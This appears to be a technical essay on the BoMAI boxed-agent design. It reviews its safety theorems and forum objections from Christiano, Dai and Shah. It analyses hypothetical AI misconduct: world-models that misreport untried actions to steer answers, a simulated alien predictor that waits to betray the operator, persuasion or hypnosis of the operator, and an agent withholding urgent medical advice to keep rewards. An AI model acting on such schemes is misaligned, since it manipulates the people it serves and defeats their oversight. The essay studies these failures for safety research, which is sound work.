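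2. Combine all the models that use more space than $\mu$ into one hypothesis, $\rho$, and follow the ratio between the probability that $\rho$ gives to the history and the probability that $\mu$ gives to it. The ratio starts at 1, and when the data really come from $\mu$, its expected value never rises. The chance that it keeps returning to $c$ or higher is at most $1/c$.
3. Choose $\beta$ so small that the prior weight of $\mu$ is more than $c$ times the combined weight of all the larger models. A larger model can then become the most probable only if the ratio in step 2 reaches $c$. So, with probability at least $1 - 1/c$, there comes an episode after which the most probable model never uses more space than $\mu$. For $c = 1000$, the chance of failure is at most one in a thousand.
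4. Suppose that after both of these episodes the most probable model is non-benign. It is $\varepsilon$-accurate, so by the assumption it uses more space than $\mu$. But step 3 ruled that out, so the model must be benign.

These steps don't depend on the reward horizon, and would hold for an agent that summed its rewards over a thousand episodes. The horizon matters in the inference from a benign model to an unambitious agent. A benign model contains no path from this episode's actions, through the outside world, to this episode's rewards. It can still contain such a path to the next episode's rewards, as when an operator goes home, thinks over what he was told, and comes back more generous. An agent that counted the rewards of both episodes would have a reason to use that path.

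Without the room, outside events could affect the current rewards in the true environment, and the Space Requirements Assumption would be false. The memory penalty keeps models larger than $\mu$ from remaining the most probable, which the data alone could not do when those models agree with $\mu$ on everything observed. The Space Requirements Assumption links size to danger, and the proof gives no independent reason to believe it. If a non-benign model could match $\mu$'s accuracy in the same space or less, the argument would fail at step 4.

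### Ten environments from OpenAI Gym

Cohen and colleagues made a first attempt to test the assumption on ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of small simulated environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, they looked at the neural-network agents that scored above the median on the public leaderboard in September 2019 and picked the one that used the least memory, measured by the width of its widest hidden layer. They measured the size of an environment by the number of variables in its state, and left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels.

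| Environment | State variables | Network width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments mostly have wider networks, but the correlation is loose. The two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of state variables, yet the network for one is four times as wide as for the other. The widths also reflect what hobbyists happened to upload, and there is no evidence that narrower networks would have failed.

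The larger problem is that this comparison doesn't closely match the assumption. The tasks are separate worlds, whereas the assumption compares a room with the same room plus its surroundings. The paper proposes, as the next step, a test on an environment that strictly contains another, and reports finding no existing data of that kind. Even such a test would show only a tendency, while the assumption covers every accurate non-benign model, including any clever one that nobody has thought of. The paper claims only that the assumption can be studied empirically.

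Commenters on the 2019 post raised a difficulty that ten more environments wouldn't settle. The operator's thoughts about what he will do after he leaves affect the rewards he gives. A model that predicts him well may therefore need to represent the future outside the room, and a non-benign model could reuse that work. Cohen answered that the reuse would have to be perfect to break his argument, and that the operator won't imagine everything outside the room that matters for accurate predictions. They were discussing the earlier assumption about computing time, but the same question applies to memory. Cohen's answer is plausible for a perfectly accurate model but weaker for the rough models that a real system would use, because a rough model of the operator's plans might take about as much memory as a rough model of his future.

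### The episodes before the theorem applies

The theorem doesn't specify the episode after which the model is always benign. It also doesn't specify how small $\beta$ has to be, since that depends on the size of $\mu$, which nobody knows.

The 2021 paper offers an informal argument for the early period. BoMAI will quickly learn, perhaps during the mentor's episodes, that it gets no more reward once the door opens. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is reasonable for plans to collect reward outside the room. It is weaker against the stored-number model, which also predicts no new rewards after the door opens but concerns rewards already recorded.

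Christiano doubted that the theorem needed special treatment of memory. If BoMAI acted on the stored-number model and tampered, that model and the true one would then make different predictions, and the false one would lose weight. The false model could cause this kind of trouble only a finite number of times, so a theorem about the distant future would still hold. Cohen saw the point, but he wanted the agent to become safe without having to do dangerous things first. Christiano agreed that this was the better goal but wasn't convinced that the design met it, because many things besides memory could cause similar trouble.

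Cohen's goal matters because the proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer running the algorithm. A successful attack would break that assumption, and the theorem would no longer guarantee any later correction. Wei Dai pointed out more broadly that one bad episode might be enough for a disaster. Cohen said he couldn't think of a plausible and dangerous model for the period before his argument applied, but added that this was weak evidence because he had taken months to notice the stored-number model.

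### Trade between episodes

Another worry is that BoMAI might cooperate with itself across episodes. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether BoMAI in episode 117 could see itself as playing a game with BoMAI in episodes 116 and 118, and trade rewards with them. They would not need to communicate. Each would help because it expected the others, which run the same algorithm, to reason the same way. A chain of such trades could make a series of myopic agents behave like a single agent with long-term goals.

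Suppose BoMAI can give up 1 unit of reward in one episode to make the operator more generous in the next, which adds 3 units there. If it does this in every episode, each episode gains 2 units overall. Cohen replied that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, meaning that it rates an action only by what the action causes. Its world-models take actions as inputs and return rewards. In episode 117, no action can change what happened in episode 116, which is already part of the history, and the rewards of episode 118 are outside the sum BoMAI maximizes. Helping the next episode would lose 1 unit and gain nothing, so BoMAI doesn't help.

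The commenter then worried that a causal decision theorist might want to build an agent that reasons differently. Another participant answered that BoMAI could build such an agent only through the operator, who would have to leave the room, which would end the episode. Cohen agreed.

A designer could instead build a Bayesian agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations. Its choice would then be evidence about what other copies of the same program do, which is the kind of evidence such a trade relies on. But BoMAI's reasons not to trade would mostly still apply. In episode 117, the agent has a full record of episode 116, so its choice tells it nothing new about what it did then, and it still doesn't count the rewards of episode 118. Copies running at the same time in different rooms could not affect each other's rewards while the doors were shut. Trade would become attractive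 if the agent chose one policy for all episodes before seeing any history, because it would then also be choosing what it does in episode 116.

Commenters raised a variant of the worry that is harder to dismiss. They imagined that BoMAI, after a poor start to episode 117, might write something that led people outside to run the same episode many times over, with high rewards. If it didn't know which run it was in, it would then expect more reward. Cohen first replied that episode 117 happens only once in each world-model. When a commenter pressed the point, he accepted that a world-model could set the reward to whatever a randomly chosen copy of the agent receives. The operator would still have to leave before anyone could make the copies, so this model has the same form as the stored-number model. The short horizon does not exclude it, so excluding it depends on the prior, with the help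 of the Space Requirements Assumption.

### What the operator takes home

Persuading the operator to give high rewards is useful within the episode, and the proof does not rule it out. Wei Dai thought it almost certain (above 90%) that, with long enough episodes and answers, the best policy would be something like hypnosis. He worried less about hypnosis itself than about BoMAI persuading the operator of a worldview that made him want to be generous to it. The operator might then spread that worldview outside. Because BoMAI would have optimised the worldview to be persuasive, it could spread widely and do lasting damage, even though BoMAI had no incentive to spread it.

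Cohen accepted that the design doesn't guarantee anything about the operator's state of mind. He compared the situation to the first nuclear reactions, when people were right to ask whether the unprecedented heat would ignite the atmosphere. But he thought a catastrophe was unlikely unless something was aiming for one, and BoMAI has no reason to give a devoted operator the skills to take over the world. Dai answered that the operator wouldn't need those skills, because a bad but very persuasive idea could limit humanity's future by itself.

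They also disagreed about whether the designers could fix the problem by trial and error. Cohen suggested dividing the room and having a second operator watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with the power to end the episode. If that failed, the designers could change the setup and try again, since in his view a failure would not be catastrophic. Dai objected that blocking one kind of manipulation after another makes the designers more likely to eventually meet a catastrophic one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one kind in fifty is catastrophic, the chance of meeting it is 2% in a single attempt and 40% after working through twenty different kinds. Cohen was not persuaded, partly because he still thought manipulation aimed at reward within the room was unlikely to be that dangerous.

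The rule that BoMAI gets no more reward once the door opens also has side effects. Dai imagined an operator who describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI would say no, because a yes would send him out of the room and reduce its reward to 0 for the remaining steps. Dai later proposed letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode at any time, so that BoMAI would have less reason to keep him in the room.

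Dai had also objected to calling such an agent "benign", and the published title uses "unambitious" instead. The 2021 paper applies "benign" only to world-models. There the term describes what the reward depends on and does not limit how the agent's words affect people afterwards.

The persuasion objection applies even if the world-model has no errors. BoMAI could correctly predict the reward for every possible message and still send the operator home with a harmful idea. If the model's predictions are false for messages that BoMAI never sends, a reasoner inside the model could choose which harmful idea the operator takes home.

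## A world-model that misreports untried actions

In the two-drafts example, a reasoner steered the agent with a false prediction about the draft the agent never showed. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, described in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* how a reasoner could do the same to BoMAI. The model he described predicts the true reward for every action the mentor might take. For other actions it can predict any reward, except that its prediction for the action it rates highest must be true. BoMAI takes that action and receives the predicted reward, so the model loses no weight. Shah thought it "not implausible" that such a model could stay the most probable one forever.

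### Four answers to one question

Suppose the operator asks a question and BoMAI has four possible answers. The mentor would give answer A. A reasoner inside a malign model wants the operator to read answer C.

| Answer | True reward | Malign model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (the mentor's choice) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 |

If the malign model is BoMAI's most probable model, BoMAI compares predicted rewards of 0.70, 0, 0.75 and 0, and gives answer C. The operator enters 0.75, which an accurate model also predicted, so the ratio between the two models' weights doesn't change. This can go on for a million episodes, and in each one BoMAI earns 0.15 less than it could have. Its history contains no sign of the loss.

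The length of the episode makes no difference. In a single-step episode, the malign model still predicts 0 for B, even though the true reward would have arrived immediately. If the episode has a thousand steps and the same four answers are available at each one, the model predicts a total reward of 750 for always giving C, 700 for always giving A and 0 for always giving B. BoMAI keeps one model for the whole episode, so it gives C a thousand times.

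A single trial of B would refute the model, because it predicts a reward of 0 and the operator enters 0.90. If the model gave 0.90 no probability, its weight drops to zero. A subtler malign model would survive longer. To keep BoMAI away from B, it only needs to predict an average below 0.75, for example by giving B an 80% chance of earning 0.90 and a 20% chance of earning 0, which averages 0.72. Each trial of B that earns 0.90 cuts its weight relative to the accurate model by a fifth, so after ten such trials it still has about a tenth of its original relative weight.

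A crude version of such a world-model is easy to program. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine that reads actions from a tape. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues specify that if a machine never again moves on to the next action, it counts as predicting a reward of 0 and a special null observation at every later step. A machine that stops when it reads B therefore predicts 0 for B and for everything after it. The operator has no way to enter the null observation, so one trial of B would eliminate this machine.

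### Waiting for someone to try B

BoMAI never tries B on its own, because it explores only by calling the mentor. In the same discussion, Christiano pointed out that a false model can do harm by predicting low rewards for untried actions. He added that if the model is also wrong about what the mentor does, the mentor will eventually test it. Shah's model avoids this test because it predicts the mentor's actions correctly.

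A real mentor might occasionally give answer B. Suppose the mentor does so in 1% of exploratory episodes, and the malign model and the accurate model each have about half the weight. An episode in which the mentor gives B would show which model is right, yielding about 0.69 nats of information, as in the earlier example with two hypotheses. The expected gain from calling the mentor is a hundredth of that, ignoring what BoMAI would learn about the mentor's habits. With $\eta = 1$, BoMAI therefore calls the mentor in about 0.7% of episodes, and the mentor gives B about once in 14,000 episodes. Until that happens, or indefinitely if the mentor never gives B, the reasoner chooses nearly all of BoMAI's answers.

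The designer could make BoMAI try random answers, which would soon find B among four options. Random answers would be almost useless for long texts, where nearly all random strings are gibberish. An agent that asked for help whenever its hypotheses disagreed would ask here, because the two models disagree about B. But BoMAI asks only when it expects the mentor's own behaviour to be informative.

### What the operator's score prevents

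The reasoner can't get BoMAI to keep giving answer D. If the model predicts D's true reward of 0.40, BoMAI prefers A. If the model predicts 0.80, BoMAI gives D once, receives 0.40, and the model loses weight. To keep its influence, the reasoner must choose an answer whose true reward is at least that of the best answer the mentor might give. In the example, that leaves A, B and C, or about 1.6 bits of choice. This constraint fits the theorem that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

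BoMAI's actions are texts, which leave far more room for choice. Suppose an answer has 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 64 symbols. Each character takes 6 bits, so the answer takes 12,000 bits. If only one text in $2^{10,000}$ would earn at least 0.70, then $2^{2,000}$ acceptable texts remain, and the reasoner has 2,000 bits of choice. If an episode allows ten such answers and the operator judges each separately, the reasoner has 20,000 bits.

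The number of bits is a poor measure of harm, since most of these texts differ only in their wording. But a few bits may be enough to cause harm when the answer guides a large decision. The BoMAI papers suggest asking for a promising agenda for cancer research, with an expert operator who bases rewards on how plausible the agenda seems. In the forum discussion, Cohen said he would also ask how to make a safe AGI without BoMAI's limits, and in the next episode ask why that design would fail. If a thousand designs would convince the operator, a reasoner inside the model could pick the one with the flaw it wants. The reward measures how good the design looks to the operator, so it doesn't rule out flaws the operator can't see.

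The planned second episode might not expose the flaw. BoMAI keeps its posterior weights, so it would use the same model to choose its criticism. That criticism has to earn as much reward as the mentor's would, but it could attack a harmless part of the design. Cohen's plan to correct such failures by trial and error is reasonable if BoMAI's errors have no purpose outside the room, but much weaker if a reasoner chooses the errors for their effects outside it.

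The 2021 paper also proposes a debate between two agents in the same sealed room, one rewarded if the operator answers yes and the other if he answers no. An intelligent opponent is meant to expose a false argument, but to do so it also needs accurate predictions about replies it has never tried. If both agents learned from similar histories with the same prior, the same malign model could become the most probable for both. That model could then predict that the most damaging reply would lose the debate.

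Each trial makes the reasoner's task harder. After BoMAI learns that B earns 0.90, a surviving model has to predict 0.90 for B, and the reasoner can only steer BoMAI to an answer that earns at least that much. This ends the reasoner's influence when there are only four answers, but with long texts it probably still has a great many options left. BoMAI's rewards come from a finite set of numbers, so many different texts will earn the top score. With an accurate model, BoMAI chooses between those texts by an arbitrary tie-break, but a malign model can determine the choice by predicting a slightly lower score for all but one.

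### How much weight the malign model needs

BoMAI plans with its most probable model, so with only two hypotheses the malign one needs more than half the weight. An agent that planned with the mixture would be easier to influence. Let $q$ be the malign model's weight and $1-q$ the accurate model's. Both predict 0.75 for C, but only the accurate model predicts any reward for B. The agent prefers C when

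$$0.75 > (1-q)\times 0.90 + q\times 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The same calculation works for any pair of answers. If the best answer earns $b$, a malign model with weight $q$ can predict 0 for it and make the agent prefer any other answer that really earns more than $(1-q)\,b$. With $b = 0.90$, the other answer has to earn more than 0.81 if the weight is one tenth, or more than 0.882 if it is one fiftieth.

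Cohen guessed in the forum discussion, without giving a calculation, that malign models with a combined tenth of the mixture, or even a fiftieth, could take over our world. That much weight does seem enough to influence the agent, because a long text has an enormous number of alternatives that earn within 2% of the best score. Whether that much influence would be enough to take over the world depends on what the operator does with the answers.

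Malign models in a mixture can also combine their weight. Suppose five of them have 4% each, an accurate model has the remaining 80%, and all five reasoners want C. The mixture predicts 0.72 for B and 0.75 for C, so the agent picks C, although no single malign model has enough weight to cause this. Cohen gave this as an important reason to plan with the most probable model. BoMAI plans with only that model, which here would be the accurate one, so it would pick B.

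However, the malign models must share a goal for this to work. Suppose two of them have 10% of the weight each. One has the goal of getting C chosen and predicts 0 for B and D. The other has the goal of getting the operator to read A, the mentor's answer, and predicts 0 for B, C and D. The mixture predicts 0.70 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.675 for C, so the agent picks B, the honest choice.

Planning with the most probable model has its own weakness, because a malign model can control the whole plan with much less than half the weight, as long as it ranks first. It can choose any answer that earns at least as much as the mentor's best. A mixture agent that gives a malign model one fiftieth of the weight would never accept an answer worth less than 98% of the best one. So the mixture is easier to influence, but a malign model with little weight can't make it accept a much worse answer.

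Episode length matters for a mixture agent because it can plan to learn during the episode. Suppose the same four answers are available at each of $m$ steps. The agent could try B once, keep giving it if it earns 0.90, and switch to C if it earns 0. With weight $q$ on the malign model, this plan has an expected total of $0.90m(1-q) + 0.75(m-1)q$, compared with $0.75m$ for always giving C. The agent then avoids B only if $q$ is more than $m/(m+5)$, which is 1/6 for one step and 2/3 for ten. Here a shorter horizon makes the agent easier to steer, because it has less time to benefit from trying B.

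The malign model can remove this difference by predicting that every reward after B in the episode will be 0. Trying B then has an expected total of $0.90m(1-q)$. The $m$ cancels, so the threshold is 1/6 for every length. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic hypothesis has the same structure, and a Turing machine that stops at B makes this prediction automatically.

### Rewards that arrive quickly

A short horizon gives an agent some protection against false predictions about the actions it takes. Suppose an agent knows that answer B earns 0.90 per step, and its episode lasts 10,000 steps. A hypothesis falsely predicts that answer D will earn 0.40 for each of the first 1,000 steps and 1 for each of the remaining 9,000, a total of 9,400 compared with 9,000 for B. An agent that trusted this hypothesis would give answer D for 1,000 steps before it found out that the larger rewards weren't coming. In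 a ten-step episode, a similar hypothesis can predict 0.40 for the first step and 1 for each of the other nine, and the agent would find out at the second step that the prediction was false.

An agent can therefore wait no longer than the rest of the episode for a reward that never arrives, so a reasoner that wants to keep its influence must make true predictions about any action it wants the agent to take. Shah's model already does this, since C earns the predicted 0.75 and the agent receives it on time. The false prediction is about B, and waiting doesn't expose it because the agent never gives that answer.

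A short horizon does not limit the reasoner's plans either. Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI does not assume the environment resets at the start of each episode. A simulated world can therefore continue from one episode to the next, so a reasoner in it can pursue its goal in stages. It might use one episode to get the operator to read a certain argument, and a later episode, after he has acted on it, to recommend the next step. Each answer only has to earn enough reward in its own episode, and BoMAI never has to value the plan's outcome.

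### Cohen's reply

Cohen had said the safety proof was meant to get predictions about untried actions to become benign "without ever being tested". Shah's model challenges this. Cohen replied that Shah had described a family of models, one for each rule for choosing which action to favor. If the rule depends on what the actions would cause outside the room, so do the model's rewards, and the second assumption of the 2019 draft excludes the model. If the rule ignores those effects, the model is benign.

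Shah at first doubted that the assumption applied. The model's rewards are true except where it predicts zero, and he argued that the zeros do not depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions. Shah thought Cohen was considering how a model could give BoMAI bad incentives, while he himself meant a model with malicious goals of its own that manipulates BoMAI. He withdrew the doubt in an edit, accepting that the non-benign versions fell under the assumption, though his first answer seems stronger than his concession.

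### The assumption in the 2019 draft

The draft's second assumption was about wasted computation. BoMAI's prior still penalised running time, and in the amnesia antechamber there was a fixed probability that the operator had to take a drug that made him forget the episode. Cohen made the assumption slightly stronger in the May 2019 version, which explains the drug's purpose. Before it can output a reward, the stored-number model has to simulate what the operator does after he leaves. What he does depends on whether he remembers the episode, so the model must guess whether he took the drug. When it guesses wrong, it has to go back and simulate the other case.

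Cohen and colleagues call this the Useless Computation Assumption. Under it, each wrong guess makes such a model take at least some fixed number of steps more than the fastest accurate model. Suppose the operator takes the drug half the time and a wrong guess adds ten steps. The model then takes five extra steps per episode on average, and with $\beta = 0.5$ its prior weight falls by a factor of about 32.

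For C, the misreporting model outputs the number that the operator enters in the room. It can do this before simulating anything that happens after he leaves, so it doesn't have to guess. The reasoner needs some idea of what C would lead to, but it doesn't have to settle on one version of the future. It can favor C because C helps its plans if the operator remembers the episode and does no harm if he forgets, so it has no wrong guesses to correct.

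Cohen's reply treats a forecast of an outside event as if it depended on the event itself. The reward that the stored-number model outputs is a simulated outside event, the state of the memory a year later. The misreporting model outputs zero for B because the program judges that B would be less useful to the reasoner, and it does so whether or not anything happens later. The assumption covers the stored-number model but not a reasoner that only makes forecasts.

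Shah also suggested that his model might run faster than the accurate one, because it could output zero immediately for actions it didn't favor. Cohen answered that only computation for the actions BoMAI actually takes counts. This is a good reply. For C, both models have to simulate the room, and the misreporting model also has to run its reasoner, which could reduce its prior weight, though it is unclear by how much. The 2019 design gave each machine a stock of extra penalty-free steps, and a reasoner could use these to choose its plan once. In each later episode, the model would only need to check the text against that plan.

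Another assumption in the May 2019 version, the No Grue Assumption, fits Shah's model better. Cohen and colleagues named it after "grue", a made-up colour that is green before some date and blue afterwards. Under this assumption, a model that runs noticeably different routines for different actions has a lower prior weight than a model that uses one of those routines for every action. The misreporting model simulates the operator for A and C and outputs zero for B and D, so it has a lower prior weight than the model that simulates the operator for all four.

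Their justification is that a machine needs more internal states to switch between routines. This works for a program with a written list of exceptions, but less well for one that simulates a world in which a reasoner decides what to output, because it runs the same simulation for every action and needs no separate instruction for B. Xu made the same point about programs that predict honestly for a million bits and then cheat. The extra length comes from specifying the reasoner, and the No Grue Assumption doesn't specify how long that is.

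### The published definition of benign

When Cohen replaced the time penalty with the memory penalty, he also replaced both assumptions with the Space Requirements Assumption, which does not rule out treating different actions differently.

The published definition calls a model benign if its rewards match some real feature that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. One such feature is "the reward the operator entered if the text was A or C, and 0 otherwise." It lies between 0 and 1, has a value after every action, and depends only on the text on the screen and the number the operator typed, both in the room. The malign model's rewards match this feature for every sequence of actions, so the model is benign under the definition as written, whatever the reasoner's motive for excluding B. The Eventual Benignity Theorem then allows BoMAI to plan with it forever.

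In Cohen's argument, the rewards would instead match a feature that depends on what happens later, such as "the reward the operator entered if next month he does what the reasoner wants, and 0 otherwise." If C leads to that outcome only 70% of the time, this feature averages about 0.53 when BoMAI gives C, but the model predicts 0.75. Even if the outcome were certain and the two matched, the model would still be benign, because the definition requires only one suitable feature.

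Read literally, the definition may be too generous, since a feature could be an arbitrarily complicated list of approved texts. Cohen and colleagues add that a non-benign model "may not model anything recognizable at all", which suggests they had more natural features in mind. If the list of approved texts doesn't count, the misreporting model is non-benign, and the Space Requirements Assumption has to exclude it. The assumption holds only if such a model, when accurate about the actions BoMAI takes, uses more memory during an episode than the true environment's model does.

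The misreporting model can use much less memory to model outside events, because it can plan between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized, and bring only a short rule into the next episode. The rule takes some memory, but the model might save memory elsewhere, because it has to be right only about texts that the mentor or BoMAI actually sends, while the true model has to predict the operator's response to every possible text. If strange texts take more memory to simulate, this could save more memory than the rule uses. With $\beta = 0.01$, a net saving of one cell would multiply the misreporting model's prior weight by 100, and a net increase of one cell would divide it by 100.

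The same problem can arise without a reasoner. In the published design, each combination of a Turing machine and a tape length is a separate hypothesis. Suppose the true model's machine needs 1,000 cells for ordinary texts and 1,010 for some strange ones. The same machine with only 1,000 cells predicts ordinary texts perfectly, fails on the strange ones, and has more prior weight than the full version. If the operator and mentor never see a strange text, nothing corrects the shortened model's errors. Those errors are accidental, since the model has no goal, but they show that a memory penalty can favor a model that is wrong about untried actions. To gain the same advantage, a malign model would have to contain a reasoner and still predict the operator with as little memory as the true model does.

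## A simulated superintelligence competing to be the best predictor

Wei Dai argued in 2019 that a malign model that misreports untried actions might win the contest for posterior weight because of the reasoner it has to run, although running one looks like a handicap. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he imagined that BoMAI's most probable model was an alien superintelligence. It would predict the operator extremely well until it made BoMAI write something that took over the operator's mind and, through him, our universe.

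Dai's concern began with a question about quantum physics. The prior in the 2019 drafts penalised running time, and Cohen thought an ordinary computer could simulate a quantum system with only a quadratic slowdown, so that 100 steps would become 10,000. Dai found three sources that gave an exponential slowdown. In that case, the true environment would start with so little weight that BoMAI might never, in practice, collect enough data to make it the most probable model. Until then, some faster program would be the most probable model, and Dai worried that the best of the faster programs might have goals.

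This alien weakens one of Cohen's reassurances about persuasion. He thought a devoted operator was unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless something was aiming for one, as the alien would be.

### Why the alien can wait

BoMAI never gives up reward in one episode to gain more in a later one. The alien doesn't collect BoMAI's rewards, so it loses nothing when an episode ends. It only needs its hypothesis to be the most probable model at the start of an episode that matters to its plans, and every good prediction makes that more likely.

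Suppose the alien's hypothesis starts with a thousandth of the weight of a crude rival. In each episode, the rival gives a probability of 0.5 to what the operator actually types, and the alien gives 0.6. The alien's weight relative to the rival's rises by a fifth each time, so the alien takes the lead after 38 episodes. As long as no better predictor catches up, it can then help BoMAI answer ten thousand routine questions and act only when the operator asks how to build a more powerful AI.

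Making the episodes shorter doesn't make this harder. Bayes' rule multiplies the same probabilities whether a million steps form one episode or a million.

### A short program or a fast one

Cohen first answered by comparing two programs. Algorithm A is whatever method the alien uses to predict the operator. Algorithm B simulates an alien that decides to run A, runs A, and at some point works out when to betray the user. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower, and the speed penalty gives it less weight.

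Dai replied that B might be much shorter. An efficient method for predicting a human could contain a huge number of special tricks, all of which A has to list, while B only has to specify a reasoner with a motive to discover them. He gave the analogy of a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that wants to go there, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be far longer. Dai added that if the speed penalty were mild enough for the true physics to win within a reasonable time, B's slowness would hardly matter and the outcome would depend on length. Cohen awarded Dai $120, the largest of the prizes he had offered for comments, for the point that simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description.

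Cohen bet that any efficient approximation to quantum physics would have "a concise and lovely mathematical description", shorter than a recipe for growing aliens who would discover it. Dai doubted that an efficient approximation exists in general, and expected that approximating a human mind would take many separate tricks. Cohen then suggested that the aliens would draw their predictions from an improved version of the universal prior. That prior would also have a short description, so a program could use it without simulating the aliens. Dai objected that aliens in a simpler world would need something like our physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience to predict ours. Cohen thought Dai might be "more or less right".

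Christiano made the same point in terms of bits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to specify and a fast approximation good enough to predict the operator takes 100,000. A program that states the approximation directly needs all 100,000 bits, while one that simulates scientists needs only the 1,000 bits of physics plus the bits that specify the scientists, who work out the approximation themselves. Even if specifying the scientists takes 10,000 bits, the second program is 89,000 bits shorter.

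But a program might do the science without simulating any scientists. Cohen proposed one that specifies the physics and then searches for the best approximation that runs fast enough. The search would add only a small constant to the program's length. Christiano replied that a brute-force search would take so long that the speed penalty would leave the program almost no weight. A clever search would be fast enough, but he doubted that any could be both faster and shorter than a reasoner with goals. Cohen had no particular algorithm in mind, though he noted that the powerful algorithms people have found useful tend to be short. Most of the disagreement is about whether a goal-free search can be about as short and fast as a reasoner with goals. Nobody in the discussion produced such a search or showed that it was impossible.

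### What generality costs

Cohen trusted the speed penalty more. He was 75% confident that growing life in a simulated world would slow the predictions down enormously, and 97% confident that running a method inside such a world would at least double its running time. Dai suggested that a program could skip evolution by having an artificial intelligence written directly into its code, with no simulated world. Cohen answered that this would be slower too, because a system that can run any prediction method runs each one more slowly than a machine built for that method alone.

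Christiano didn't accept this. He argued that a program could let the aliens write new functions and run them directly on the underlying machine, at full speed, and that even a bug in the simulation's code might give them that access. Dai pointed out that not every machine allows this. The C programming language, for example, has no built-in way to run a string of text as fast as compiled C code. Christiano agreed that the trick works only for some universal machines. In BoMAI, each world-model is a separate Turing machine with a fixed table of rules, so an alien inside one can't add new rules.

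The table could still include the most useful rules from the start. Dai proposed building the important inner loops of the prediction method into the machine, and Christiano added that the innermost part of a single loop would give almost all of the saving. Suppose the method spends 99.9% of its time in one loop. A reasoner with this loop built in that runs everything else ten times more slowly takes 0.999 + 0.01 = 1.009 times as long as the direct method. Its generality then slows it by less than 1%, rather than by a factor of ten.

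Cohen replied that each routine built into the machine makes its description longer. Once all of them are built in, the machine is just the prediction method plus a betrayal, and the method alone is shorter. He thought the two extremes were safe and asked for a specific loop that would make something in between dangerous. Neither Dai nor Christiano named one, but their argument only requires a program that is slightly slower than the direct method and much shorter. Whether that program wins depends on how many extra bits of length count the same as one extra step of running time.

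### How severe the penalty has to be

In the drafts, the constant $\beta$ set the trade-off between program length and computation steps. Each additional step per episode multiplied a model's weight by $\beta$, so a program of length $\ell$ that took $t$ steps per episode had a weight of roughly $2^{-\ell}\beta^{t}$.

Suppose a direct predictor is 10,000 bits long and takes a million steps, while an alien predictor is 500 bits long and takes three million steps. With $\beta = 0.999$, the alien predictor's two million extra steps add a penalty of about 2,900 bits. It is 9,500 bits shorter, so it wins by about 6,600 bits. With $\beta = 0.99$, the penalty is about 29,000 bits, and the direct predictor wins by about 19,500 bits.

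The stricter penalty also makes the true model take longer to overtake the direct predictor. Christiano estimated that a simulation of real physics would take at least $10^{15}$ steps per episode. With $\beta = 0.99$, this penalizes the true model by about $1.45 \times 10^{13}$ bits. If it gained 100 bits on the direct predictor per episode, it would need about 145 billion episodes to catch up.

Cohen offered an informal solution to this delay, though he called the solution "shady". He suggested treating the best predictions possible within a limited number of steps as if they were the truth. The same theorems would then apply to the faster models, and BoMAI would become benign much sooner. If the reasoning failed but $\beta$ was low enough to be safe, he expected BoMAI to be useless but harmless.

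Christiano thought the only good arguments for the speed penalty applied in the limit where the prior ignores length and counts only running time, because that limit rules out all reasoning. Short of that limit, the necessary penalty depends on the physics and is larger for a world that is harder to compute. Dai described the other end, where $\beta$ is tiny and the most probable model only copies random bits from its noise tape to its output. As $\beta$ rises, the most probable model predicts better and better, until at some value it might be an intelligence with goals.

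Cohen recommended approaching the dangerous range of $\beta$ from below. Dai replied that this requires knowing where the range starts, which nobody can find out safely by trial and error. He also wasn't sure that any value below it would be useful, because a BoMAI that could answer "how do you build a safe unbounded AGI?" might already need a model clever enough to be dangerous.

Dai then noticed that a fixed penalty does not keep BoMAI away from the clever models forever. The penalty depends on the steps per episode and is applied once, while the advantage of accuracy grows with every episode. For any positive $\beta$, BoMAI therefore moves to more and more accurate models, only more slowly if $\beta$ is small. Cohen agreed about the long run, but said the penalty only has to outweigh the difference in length between a malign model and a benign one that predicts equally well, not the advantage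 of accuracy. He added that, in the proofs, a single $\beta$ does this for all the models at once. His logic is right, but it still depends on the malign model being slower. Dai thought informal reasoning couldn't settle the matter and they needed to work out the mathematics.

Cohen's most practical suggestion was to limit running time, starting low and raising the limit by a constant factor each episode until BoMAI reaches human-level performance. (His comment excludes models that use too few steps, but the argument only works with an upper limit.) Suppose every malign model takes at least twice as long as its benign counterpart, and the limit rises by 50% each time. The first limit that allows the benign model is then less than 1.5 times that model's running time, so it still excludes the malign one, and the designer could stop raising it there. But if the malign model takes only 1.009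 times as long, the limit would have to rise by less than 1% at a time, and the designer would have to know that.

### Free preparation in the first draft

Christiano next looked at the formal definition of the prior and found that it didn't penalise all of the running time. A first program wrote out the description of a Turing machine, and that machine then made the predictions. The prior penalised only the running time of the second stage, which made the table of stored predictions possible.

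The same gap would help the aliens. A short program could simulate a civilisation for any length of time, let it design a fast predictor, and output that predictor as the description of the second machine. The time the aliens spent thinking would not count against them, so Cohen's argument that they would be too slow would no longer apply. Christiano thought malign consequentialists probably did take over this version of the prior after a finite time.

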